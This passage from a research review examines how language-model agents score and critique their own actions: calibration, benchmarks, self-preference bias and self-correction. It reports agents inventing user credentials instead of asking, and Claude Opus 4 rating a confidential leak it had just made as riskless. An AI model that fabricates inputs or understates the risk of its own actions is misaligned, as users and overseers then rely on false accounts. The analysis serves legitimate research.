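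The action's own probability did worse than chance on Mind2Web, so the actions that GPT-5.4 was most likely to write were less often right. Reversing the score wouldn't be a general solution, since on the phone tasks the likelier actions were better. (The live-web figure is missing from the table because the service returned no probabilities for 46% of the steps, and the experimenters filled in 0.5.)

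The rows are not all comparable, because two baselines, stated confidence and PRO, each scored their own set of actions, while the other methods in the table scored a shared set. For stated confidence, the agent wrote an action and its confidence in one reply. PRO uses the probabilities of five sampled replies. The fall in ECE from 0.500 to 0.176 therefore reflects both a better critic and different actions.

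### A record of past judgments

The method in the last row, Critic Experience Bank, leaves the model unchanged and gives it a memory. After each task, the same model rereads the whole trajectory and labels every step as productive or unproductive. It does this five times, and each step gets the majority label. Software then stores each step with its task, a summary of the page, the response to the action, the label and the critic's original score.

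When the agent proposes an action, the software finds stored steps with similar wording and adds the two closest productive steps and the two closest unproductive ones to the critic's prompt. For the premature press of "Find a table", the prompt might include an earlier press on another site that the critic had scored 0.8 and later labelled unproductive. The prompt also contains the current task's history and a warning if the agent is repeating a recent action.

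The bank starts empty, and the critic's advantage over the same critic without a bank grew over a stream of 150 tasks. The method had the best or joint-best ECE, Brier score and AUC in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Zeng and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time for GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, using identical actions throughout.

| Version | ECE | Brier | AUC |
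|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.704 |
| No warning about repetition | 0.193 | 0.212 | 0.695 |
| One hindsight label instead of five | 0.204 | 0.233 | 0.676 |
| Random records from the bank | 0.218 | 0.236 | 0.682 |
| Productive records only | 0.241 | 0.258 | 0.671 |
| No bank | 0.318 | 0.332 | 0.672 |

The bank mainly corrects the level of the scores. Its records cut the ECE almost in half, but they raise the AUC, which measures how well the critic orders steps, only from 0.672 to 0.704. Random records achieve about 70% of the ECE reduction, so the benefit may come more from showing the critic how often its confident judgments were wrong than from finding a closely matching case.

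The hindsight labels seem good enough for this purpose. When the experimenters filled the bank with the benchmark's true labels instead, the ECE on Mind2Web fell only slightly further, to 0.169. On the phone tasks, the model's own labels achieved 61% of the gain from true labels. The Mind2Web result is less general, though, because under the hindsight prompt, a step counts as productive if it selected the element "a careful annotator would pick", which is close to the benchmark's own rule. The critic may therefore be learning some of the benchmark's conventions.

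### Do low scores find the bad steps?

In the first of three accuracy tests, Zeng and colleagues dropped the lowest-scored half of GPT-5.4's Mind2Web steps and measured the share of good steps among the rest. That share rose from 19.4% to 28.8% with the bank's scores and to 23.4% with stated confidence after reasoning, but fell to 12.4% with the action's probability. The bank's scores worked best, but more than two-thirds of the remaining steps were still bad. On live websites, the bank's scores raised the share of good steps from 30.3% to 46.8%.

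In the second test, an imaginary reviewer perfectly corrects the three lowest-scored steps of each task, and a task succeeds if all its steps are then right. With the bank's scores, success on Mind2Web rises from 2.1% to 23.7%. Most of this gain comes from the corrections and very little from the choice of steps. Success still reaches 20.7% when the action's probability picks the steps, although that score orders steps worse than chance. Three corrections repair any task of three steps or fewer, however the steps are ranked. A reviewer who knew which steps were wrong would reach 34.9%. On the phone tasks, the bank reaches 54.6%, just above the 53.3% for confidence after reasoning. The simulation leaves the later pages unchanged after a correction, but a real correction would lead the agent to different pages.

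In the third test, GPT-5.4 reconsidered a quarter of its steps in 200 Mind2Web tasks. The share of good steps rose from 18.3% to 23.4% when those steps were chosen using the bank, and to 19.7% when they were chosen at random. Choosing only steps known to be wrong raised it to 23.6%, so here using the bank worked almost as well as knowing which steps were wrong.

### A constant guess has a better Brier score

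Despite these gains, the bank's scores are poor probabilities when judged by the benchmarks' own rules. On Mind2Web, 19.4% of the steps count as good, so a critic that always answered 0.194 would have a Brier score of $0.194 \times 0.806 = 0.156$. The bank's Brier score on the same steps is 0.206, which is worse. The bank doesn't clearly win on the other benchmarks either.

| Benchmark | Good steps | Brier score of a constant guess | Brier score of the bank |
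|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 19.4% | 0.156 | 0.206 |
| Mind2Web-Live | 30.3% | 0.211 | 0.225 |
| AMEX | 68.7% | 0.215 | 0.216 |
| InterCode-Bash | 40.9% | 0.242 | 0.301 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the constant guess requires knowing the share of good steps in advance. The constant guess also has an AUC of 0.5, so it would be useless in every selection test above. Someone with a few hundred labelled steps could use them to rescale the bank's scores, and the rescaled scores would probably beat the constant guess, since their order is informative. Without that correction, a score of 0.6 from this critic doesn't mean the step has a 60% chance of being good.

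### Disputed labels

The share of good steps on Mind2Web is low partly because a step counts as good only if it matches a recorded human demonstration. If the person in the recording set the date first, an agent that starts with the party size is marked wrong, although the two steps are equally useful.

The bank's scores are more accurate when measured against the more permissive labels that Zeng and colleagues obtained by using a language model as a judge. For GPT-5.4 on Mind2Web, the judge changed 18.9% of all steps from bad to good and 6.6% from good to bad, which raised the share of good steps to 31.7%. With these labels, the bank's ECE drops to 0.076 and its AUC rises to 0.835. Its Brier score of 0.159 is now clearly better than the constant guess's score of 0.217.

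The permissive labels may be closer to the truth. But the judge was also GPT-5.4, and it read the agent's stated reasons. The same model therefore chose the action, scored it and decided whether the score was right, so a mistake it made in all three roles would count as accuracy. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two sets of labels doesn't establish which is better. On live websites, the permissive labels had the opposite effect, lowering the bank's AUC from 0.764 to 0.667.

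Human checks confirm that comparing actions with a demonstration rejects many good ones. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Grounded Preferences*, examined 100 pairs of actions from WebArbiter, a data set for training web critics. In 30 of them, the action labelled as worse was a valid alternative. The team's own data set had 12 such errors per 100 pairs, even after a strong model had filtered it.

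In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave up matching for this reason and had people judge whether each action was a valid step towards the goal. But people also disagree with each other. In *AgentProcessBench* by Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), two trained annotators gave the same label to 89.1% of steps. They could see labels suggested by three models, which may have raised their agreement. When a separate group labelled 100 of the trajectories without suggestions, 84.1% of its labels matched the originals. A model with 85% accuracy on such labels would therefore match them about as often as another person would.

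*Beyond Binary* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for critics of screen-based agents label only one action per page as right or wrong. Such labels can't show whether a critic scores scrolling past a button as a smaller mistake than deleting the user's account.

### Small models on their own work

Two other studies asked small models for their confidence at every step. In *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025) trained an agent from Llama-3.2-11B to solve school mathematics problems by sending formulas to a calculator, and to answer a series of questions about a text. The table gives the AUC for detecting errors from step-by-step scores.

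| Scorer | Mathematics | Questions about a text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's stated confidence | 0.546 | 0.624 |
| Untrained Llama-3.2-11B | 0.676 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama-3.2-11B trained on labelled answers | 0.907 | 0.952 |

Only the first row is the agent's opinion of its own work, but the second comes close because the agent started as the same model. The last row shows that a model of this size can learn to recognise the errors from labelled examples. In 60 of 879 mathematics problems, the agent reached the right answer through a faulty step. Its step-by-step confidence flagged none of these cases, while the trained scorer flagged 60% of them.

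Scoring step by step is sometimes less accurate than scoring the whole solution. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini had an AUC of 0.880 when it gave one score to the whole solution and 0.670 when it scored the steps separately.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B at each step how likely the whole attempt was to succeed. The estimate is closer to a Q-value than to a judgment about the step. Before any extra training, its estimates had an AUC of 0.517 and 0.578 in two text-based game worlds and 0.462 in the WebShop simulation. These figures partly reflect missing answers. In one WebShop test, the untrained model wrote its confidence in the required format only 8% of the time, and the software replaced missing values with 0.5.

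Hathidara also predicted success using only the step's position in the attempt and the length of the model's output. This predictor, which uses no information about the action itself, had an AUC of 0.787 to 0.855 across the three environments. A critic could therefore look accurate even if its scores simply fell as an attempt went on.

The AUCs from Zeng and colleagues have a related weakness, because they compare steps from different pages and tasks. A critic could get a high AUC by giving low scores on difficult websites, even if it couldn't distinguish between the four moves on one booking form. Tests that offer several actions for the same page avoid this problem.

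### Tests on prepared actions

Most benchmarks for step judges supply the actions in advance, so they mainly measure how well a model judges the work of others. The table shows the newest or best general-purpose models in four of these benchmarks. None of the four includes the flagship models of late 2026.

| Benchmark | What the judge does | Simple baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebPRMBench (web) | Prefers the right action to four others | 20% | Gemini 3.7 Flash 68.7%, GPT-5 66.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 65.9% |
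| ToolPRMBench (tool calls) | Picks the better of two calls | 50% | Claude Haiku 4.5 75.1%, GPT-5 74.4% |
| AgentProcessBench (tool use) | Labels each step as good, neutral or bad | About 60% | Gemini 3 Flash 81.6%, GPT-5.2 70–75% |
| OS-Critic Bench (computer use) | Accepts or rejects one action | 50% | GPT-5 68.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 66.9% |

The web test most closely resembles a critic's work in a search. In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), each case has one preferred action and four rejected ones, and a judge passes only if it ranks the preferred action above all four. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5 ranked the preferred action above a single rejected one 82.6% of the time. If its errors were spread evenly, it would pass only 46% of cases, but it passed 66.5%, which means that its errors cluster on certain pages. A nine-billion-parameter model trained on the team's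 data passed 68.3%, about the same as the best general models.

The averages for tool calls don't show how badly models did on one set of tasks. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drew its pairs from four older benchmarks. GPT-5 chose correctly 83–87% of the time on three of them, but only 44.1% of the time on the fourth, a set of multi-step tasks with simulated software. The Claude and Gemini models also scored below 50% on the fourth. A judge that only lacked information would score near 50%, so these models seem to prefer the wrong action for some systematic reason.

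In one example from that set, a user wants to copy some files, but the copying tool works only within the current folder. The correct action is to change folders first, and the rejected action tries to copy the files immediately. The rejected action looks like more progress, as did the premature press of "Find a table", and this might explain the result. Faulty labels are another possible cause, although people agreed with 96% of a sample of 100 labels that had passed the benchmark's checks by other models.

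The judges in *AgentProcessBench* read the finished trajectory before labelling its steps, an advantage that an agent lacks in the middle of a task. Even so, the best of 20 models found the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 65.8% of trajectories. The two judges that Fan and colleagues examined in detail called too many steps good and had most trouble with neutral ones. Based on the published share of each label, a judge that always answered "good" would label about 60% of steps correctly on average. On the same kind of simulated-software tasks that GPT-5 did poorly on in the previous test, this judge would get about 76%, more than any version of GPT-5.2 achieved.

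Three of the five models that produced the steps also served as judges. The results combine the steps from all five models, so they don't show how well any of the three scored its own steps.

*Bel* (2026) raises a different doubt about such benchmarks. Its trained scorer reached 81.8% on 428 web steps from an older test, on which earlier commercial judges had scored 62.9–68.5%. Without the screenshot, it still reached 70.8%, so a critic can apparently get many of these labels right from the text alone.

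Only the computer-use benchmark allows a rough comparison between models judging their own actions and models judging another model's. Wu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B propose all 738 actions and then judge them, which it did with 58.3% accuracy. GPT-5 was about ten points more accurate, but it is a much stronger model. Qwen3-VL-8B, which is similar in size to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and hadn't proposed the actions, reached 61.0%. With 738 actions, a gap of less than three points could easily be chance, so this test gives little evidence that judging its own proposals made Qwen2.5-VL-7B less accurate.

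## Why do models misjudge their own actions?

A model can misjudge its own action because the task is hard or because it overrates actions it chose itself. Asking it to score the action again in a new conversation may be enough to fix the second problem, but it won't help if the model can't predict, for example, what a booking site does when the date is left unchanged.

### Actor and critic share blind spots

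*A Study on Leveraging Search and Self-Feedback for Agent Reasoning* (K, Yuan et al., 2025) tested agents that call software tools while talking to a user. When a user asked to register an account but gave no name or password, the agent often made up values such as "newuser" and "newpassword" instead of asking. The same model then wrote feedback on the call and did not flag the made-up values.

Guiding a tree search with this feedback made the agents worse. For Claude 3 Haiku, the F1 score, which combines the share of its calls that were right with the share of the needed calls that it made, fell from 0.638 to 0.605. Telling the critic to penalise invented details lowered it further, to 0.582. What helped was a separate check that took one detail at a time and asked whether the user had provided it, which raised F1 to 0.663. So Haiku could often answer the narrow question, but didn't raise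 it when judging the call as a whole. (The check was less successful with Claude 3 Sonnet, which began asking users to confirm things they had already said.)

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had eleven open models solve problems with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's in cases where exactly one was right. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.90 respectively. But when its own answer was wrong, the strongest solver, Qwen2.5-72B, still chose it 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. Whatever caused the model's wrong answer presumably also caused it to misjudge that answer.

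A critic catches fewer of the actor's errors when it tends to make the same ones. Suppose the actor misreads the date on 10% of booking forms. A critic that independently misreads 10% of forms would miss the actor's error on about 1% of all forms, but a critic that misreads the same forms as the actor would miss it on 10%.

A different model should judge a model's actions better than the model itself does, though not as well as a fully independent judge would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) compared language models with a decision model, another kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the decision model's confident errors, even at high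 reasoning effort. Shared training could explain this, but so could unstated marking conventions or disagreement among the human raters, and the data aren't enough to tell which is right.

### Effects that are not on the page yet

A model that scores an action without seeing its result can misjudge it. Pressing "Find a table" on a booking site looks like an obvious next step, but it could be a mistake, depending on what the site does with the default date. Real tool calls can be irreversible, so the search in K and colleagues' experiment never ran them, and the critics had to score each call without seeing its result. The experiment doesn't show how much the results would have helped.

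Planning puzzles allow a cleaner test, because written rules determine what every action does. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote plans for rearranging stacks of blocks, then checked and revised its own plans for up to ten rounds. Whether a plan works depends partly on facts that the problem doesn't state. In one example, the plan's ninth move is to pick up a block that its sixth move covered with another.

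The critic's full instructions were to look up each action's preconditions, check that they held, and write down the resulting arrangement. Bohnet and colleagues then removed these instructions piece by piece in tests on 1,000 problems.

| What the critic received | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| (First attempts, before any critique) | 55–57% |
| Rules of the puzzle and the three-part check | 79.5% |
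| The three-part check without the rules | 74.4% |
| Only an instruction to verify each action | 64.0% |
| Only a general request to reason step by step | 57.5% |

The last version was no better than having no critic, given a margin of error of about three points. Most of the benefit came from making the model work out the effects of each action. A web agent can try to do this too, but it has no rule book for what a button on a booking site does, so the critic has to guess from other sites or wait until the agent has pressed the button.

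### Text that a model recognises as its own

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. Each model then compared one of its summaries with one by a person or another model. In separate questions, it chose the better summary and the one it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and all three models showed some preference for their own.

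Panickssery and colleagues next trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised accuracy above 90%. The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. They also labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary wrongly labelled as theirs. Swapping had no clear effect on the other set, or with Llama 2 on either set.

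A model can prefer its own work without being biased if the work is better. In Chen and colleagues' mathematics test, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.6% of the cases where it preferred its own answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts an independent quality score from the score the model gives its own text, and counts only the difference as self-preference.

Even that may overstate the bias, because a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to judge answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse. If $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for an answer over the reference, then the self-preference is

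$$\Delta = s(\text{own worse answer}) - s(\text{another model's worse answer}).$$

Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. On the same two sets of news articles that Panickssery and colleagues had used, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 47–49% chance of winning, but gave other models' inferior summaries a chance about 18 to 23 points higher. Some bias remained elsewhere, including 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B on general knowledge, though that figure comes from only 50 questions. Most of the apparent self-preference therefore came from the difficulty of judging problems that the model couldn't solve.

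Two papers disagree about how much self-preference remains after accounting for wording. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) expresses self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. On programming tasks, the ratio was still 1.48 among the outputs each judge found least surprising, so familiar wording doesn't explain all of it, and it rose to 1.88 for outputs the judge recognised as its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style altogether by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200. The models then rated all the selections without knowing which model had made them. After the researchers adjusted for the selections' quality and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same marks, the average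 self-preference was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

Agents' actions are more like these selections than like news summaries, since a command like "CLICK 12" has hardly any style. A model's general preference for its own work also can't distort a ranking like Agent Q's, because every candidate comes from the same model and the preference would raise all their scores equally. It could still do harm when an agent uses a score to decide whether to take an action, or when candidates from several models compete.

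### The same action in the model's own turn

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, some from the user and some from the model itself. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) kept the actions the same and changed only which turn they appeared in. In the neutral version, a user's message described the action and asked for a rating. In the other versions, the action appeared in the model's own turn, and the model rated it either in the same reply or in the next one.

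In a test on code repairs, neutral ratings separated working from faulty repairs almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model gave its rating one turn after the repair, and to 0.89 when it gave both in the same reply. The ratings rose mostly for faulty repairs. In a simulation with company emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the neutral version but 0 when it had just leaked the document. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving the model more room to reason had no consistent effect.

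In the coding tests, the bias was much weaker, and often absent, when another model had written the code. Benchmarks that supply prepared actions can therefore miss the bias and make a model look better at judging its own actions than it is.

Agent Q's critic reads the candidate actions as a list in a separate prompt, which should avoid most of this problem. An agent that writes an action and its confidence in one reply is more exposed to it. GPT-5.4's confidence was no better than chance on web tasks in this format, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether self-attribution was the reason.

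Simply telling the model who wrote the action mattered much less. Khullar and colleagues found that this usually moved a model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Chae and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their experiment, models rated a selection 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", whoever had really made it. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its ratings for work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its ratings for work labelled as another model's.

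The results differ less than they appear to, because 0.43 points on that scale corresponds to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the label raised the overall rating by only 0.2 points out of ten and slightly lowered the feasibility rating. Labels may also matter more for stories, where there is little to check, than for insecure code.

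### Persuasive reasoning

An action usually comes with a rationale, and a fluent rationale might raise a critic's score even when the page gives no reason to. The evidence for this is indirect. Zhou and colleagues' judge preferred structured wrong solutions to bare guesses, though that preference may have been reasonable. Roytburg and colleagues suspect that a persuasive style explains why some self-preference remained after their control on general-knowledge questions, but they didn't test this. A direct test would compare a critic's scores for the same click with a confident rationale, a hesitant one and none.

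Hiding the rationale from the critic would also hide what the agent meant to do, so the critic would miss the mistaken clicks that Agent Q's critic seems to have caught.

Chen and colleagues found that models acting as critics were less likely to choose their own wrong answers when they reasoned before giving a verdict. With Roytburg and colleagues' control in place, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen models tended to favour themselves more when they reasoned first.

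### Can a model find mistakes it could not avoid?

These weaknesses would matter less if a model could catch its mistakes by rechecking its work. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether it can.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model answers a question, reviews its answer and answers again with no outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

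Earlier papers reported gains on the same tasks, but their software compared each answer with the correct one and ended the review as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. The high score is unsurprising because a model told that its choice is wrong can pick another option.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 puzzles whose solutions a program can check. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it, wrote a critique if it found fault, and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. Success fell from 5% to 3% in the Game of 24, from 16% to 2% in graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, and from 4% to 0% in a block puzzle with misleading names for the moves. In Blocksworld, the same puzzle with ordinary names, success rose from 40% to 55%.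 When a program judged the solutions instead, success rose on all four tasks.

Bohnet and colleagues got much larger gains in December 2025. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 49.8% to 89.3%, close to the 91.5% it reached with a program as the judge. On a delivery-planning task, it improved from 60.7% to 93.2%. On Blocksworld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o also improved by more than 20 points, while the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve.

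| | Huang and colleagues | Stechly and colleagues | Bohnet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mathematics, common sense, factual questions | Game of 24, graph colouring, block puzzles | Block puzzles, deliveries, moving through rooms |
| Main models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, Llama 2 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro and others from 2024 |
| Critic's instructions | Review the answer and find problems | Judge and criticise the solution | Check every action against the rules and track its effects |
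| Use of correct answers | Only in a comparison condition | Only in a comparison condition | Solved examples in the prompts |
| Effect of self-critique | Accuracy mostly fell | Fell on three tasks, rose on Blocksworld | Rose on nearly all tasks |

Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. Both planning studies found an improvement on Blocksworld, the task they share. Blocksworld is a block puzzle with rules for checking each move, which common-sense questions lack.

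The wording and notation of a prompt can also determine whether self-critique produces a large gain or almost none. In another test, Bohnet and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro on Blocksworld with the critique templates from Stechly and colleagues. When the problems were in ordinary English, critique raised the success rate only from 18.5% to 19.2%. When the same model was given problems in a formal planning language and a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rate rose from 39.2% to 65.0%.

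Details of the experiment also weaken the newer result somewhat. The planning prompts contained 16 solved problems, and the 89.3% figure relied on eight example critiques whose verdicts agreed with a checking program. The first attempt could contain only the plan, while the critic could reason about every move, so some of the gain may come from letting the model reason at all. Huang and colleagues raised a similar objection to earlier work. In one writing task, the model scored 81.8% with a more complete first prompt, but 75.1% when self-correction was added.

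Extra attempts alone are a less likely explanation. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of 15 GPT-4 answers on Blocksworld, the success rate was 42%, barely above the 40% for a single answer.

None of these three studies covers a model from 2025 or 2026, so the title of the 2023 paper shouldn't be read as a claim about current systems. The 2026 evidence is mixed. In Zeng and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 improved its web steps by using its own scores and record of past judgments to choose which ones to reconsider. But Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in models as recent as GPT-5.

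### When checking is easier than doing

Optimism about self-critique rests on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. The difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them is called the generation–verification gap. If a share $p$ of the model's answers is right, and its critic accepts a share $t$ of the right answers and $f$ of the wrong ones, then the share of right answers among those accepted is

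$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}.$$

This is higher than $p$ exactly when $t > f$. The table applies the formula to the acceptance rates that Stechly and colleagues measured for GPT-4.

| Task | Right at first try ($p$) | Right answers accepted ($t$) | Wrong answers accepted ($f$) | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 79.3% | 10.4% | 29% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 4.2% | 6.5% | 11% |
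| Blocksworld | 40% | 84.5% | 18.6% | 75% |

In the Game of 24, the critic is fairly good, but most of the answers it accepts are wrong because wrong answers are so common. An accuracy of 29% would still be a large improvement on 5%, but the loop ended at 3%. Stechly and colleagues measured the acceptance rates on a set that included easier puzzles, which may explain some of the difference. They also found that GPT-4's written critiques were full of mistakes, and each critique went into the prompt for the next attempt. A system that uses only the critic's score avoids this problem. Tree of Thoughts, which used GPT-4's judgments only to choose between partial solutions, did far better on the same 100 puzzles.

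Graph colouring is a standard example of a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, since a short program can compare the two ends of every connection. Yet GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Stechly and colleagues conclude that checking may not be easier than solving for language models, which they think retrieve approximate matches from their training data more than they compute. Bohnet and colleagues' results suggest more narrowly that, at least for the block puzzles, checking becomes easy when the model writes down every intermediate state. Even when the moves had misleading names, Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well with its own judgments (37.8%) as with a program's (37.3%).

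Some, but not all, of the work of judging a single step's usefulness is easier than completing the task. When a model is making a booking, for example, a critic can check whether a click matches its stated purpose, or whether the form still shows the wrong date, by comparing two things it can already see. Such checks can catch many real mistakes.

A Q-value is different because it depends on everything that happens after the action. Bohnet and colleagues' critic had a complete plan to check, whereas a web agent's critic usually has one move and not the moves that will follow. To recognize that scrolling down is the best move on the members-only booking site, the critic has to plan most of the booking itself. It has to work out that the form will require a log-in, that the link is at the bottom of the page, and that the agent can return to the form afterwards.

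## When does acting on the scores help?

Scores affect a task only when software acts on them. The simplest way to do this is to have the agent propose several actions and take the one with the highest score. A tree search follows several lines of action before it commits to one. Software can also let the agent work as usual and intervene only when a score is bad. It might send the agent back to an earlier page or pause it for a review, as in Zeng and colleagues' tests with Critic Experience Bank.

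### Choosing among K candidates

A short calculation shows how the critic's errors limit the benefit of extra candidates. Again let $p$ be the share of good proposals, and $t$ and $f$ the shares of good and bad ones that the critic accepts. Software picks at random among the accepted candidates, or among all $K$ if the critic accepts none. With $a = pt + (1-p)f$ as the overall share accepted, the chance of picking a good action is

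$$P_K = \bigl(1-(1-a)^K\bigr)\,\frac{pt}{a} + (1-a)^K\,\frac{p(1-t)}{1-a}.$$

As $K$ grows, $(1-a)^K$ goes to zero and $P_K$ approaches $pt/a$, the share of accepted actions that are good. The table uses $p = 0.4$ and a critic that is equally accurate on good and bad actions.

| Critic's accuracy | 1 candidate | 2 | 4 | 8 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 50% | 58% | 61% | 61% |
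| 80% | 40% | 54% | 67% | 72% | 73% |
| 90% | 40% | 59% | 77% | 85% | 86% |
| 100% | 40% | 64% | 87% | 98% | 100% |

With a critic that is 70% accurate, going from four candidates to eight doubles the work and adds three points. The real gain is probably smaller, because the calculation treats the candidates as independent, but samples from one model tend to be similar.

More candidates can also make the choice worse. Suppose 30% of candidates are good and score 0.8, 68% are bad and score 0.3, and the remaining 2% are bad but overrated, with a score of 0.95. Pressing "Find a table" too early could be one of these overrated actions. Software that takes the highest score succeeds only if the list contains a good action and no overrated ones, which has probability $0.98^K - 0.68^K$ for $K$ candidates. That is 30% for one candidate and 81% for eight, but only 52% for 32. With 32 candidates, the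 list contains an overrated action almost half of the time, and the software always picks it because it has the highest score.

### An accuracy threshold for tree search

In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate a critic must be for a search to be worthwhile. Their generator, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries and short programs for grade-school mathematics. They compared three ways of using a critic: re-ranking, which scores a few complete programs and picks the best; repeated correction, which revises a program for up to ten rounds; and tree search, which builds a program line by line or clause by clause.

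The first experiment used a simulated critic with access to the right result, which returned the true score with a set probability and the opposite score otherwise. When that probability was 80% or less, tree search did worse than both simpler methods, re-ranking and repeated correction. At 90%, tree search improved sharply and began to beat them. Repeated correction was usually no better than re-ranking until the critic was perfect.

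The real critics mostly fell short of that level. The table shows results on Spider, a set of database questions, where the generator got 62.3% right with no critic. The critic's accuracy is how often it scored a correct query above a wrong one.

| Critic | Accuracy | Re-ranking | Repeated correction | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, judging its own queries | 58.2% | 57.5% | 51.7% | 55.5% |
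| The same, with the results of running them | 83.6% | 65.5% | 62.0% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, with the results | 90.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Perfect critic | 100% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

When the model judged its own queries without running them, it did worse than if it had kept its first answer. Running the queries helped every method, partly because the software could then reject any query that crashed. But even at the 90% threshold, tree search with GPT-3.5-Turbo was no better than re-ranking, so reaching the threshold doesn't guarantee a gain. Tree search was also much slower than re-ranking, taking 296 seconds per question instead of 17 on a harder set of database questions with CodeLlama-13B as the critic.

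The failures resemble the deceptive actions in the calculation. When a wrong partial program got a high score, tree search committed to it and explored little else. In 37 cases on Spider, re-ranking succeeded where repeated correction failed. In 15 of those, the correction loop found the right query but then replaced it with a wrong one that the critic scored higher.

Koh and colleagues' web agent improved from 24.5% to 37.0% with tree search, but they compared search with no search. Chen and colleagues compared it with picking the best of a few complete attempts, so both results can hold. The 90% figure comes from a 2023 model writing short programs and may not carry over to websites, where an agent can often recover from a wrong click. As a rough comparison, GPT-5 picked the right web action over a single wrong one 82.6% of the time in Peng and colleagues' test.

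### Self-scores against a vote

K and colleagues, who studied tool-calling agents that invented passwords, also tested self-scores on grade-school mathematics. A model wrote and revised complete solutions in a tree search of up to ten rounds, and scored each solution itself. The researchers then compared ways of picking the final answer from the tree.

| How the final answer was picked | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3 Sonnet |
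|---|---|---|
| No search | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Highest self-score | 85.4% | 68.5% |
| Most common answer | 90.5% | 78.6% |
| Search with access to the correct answer | 96.4% | 92.3% |

The last row shows that the search could usually reach a right answer. But the self-scores were poor at picking it out, and a simple vote did better. Taking the highest self-score also lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 81.3% to 77.6%, though it raised the much weaker Mistral 7B's from 42.6% to 46.9%.

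On ToolTalk, the tool-calling test, search guided by self-scores reduced the share of Sonnet's calls that were correct from 65.6% to 50.2%. Giving the critic a few hand-scored examples of invented and genuine details raised Haiku's F1 score to 0.615, still below the 0.638 it had without search.

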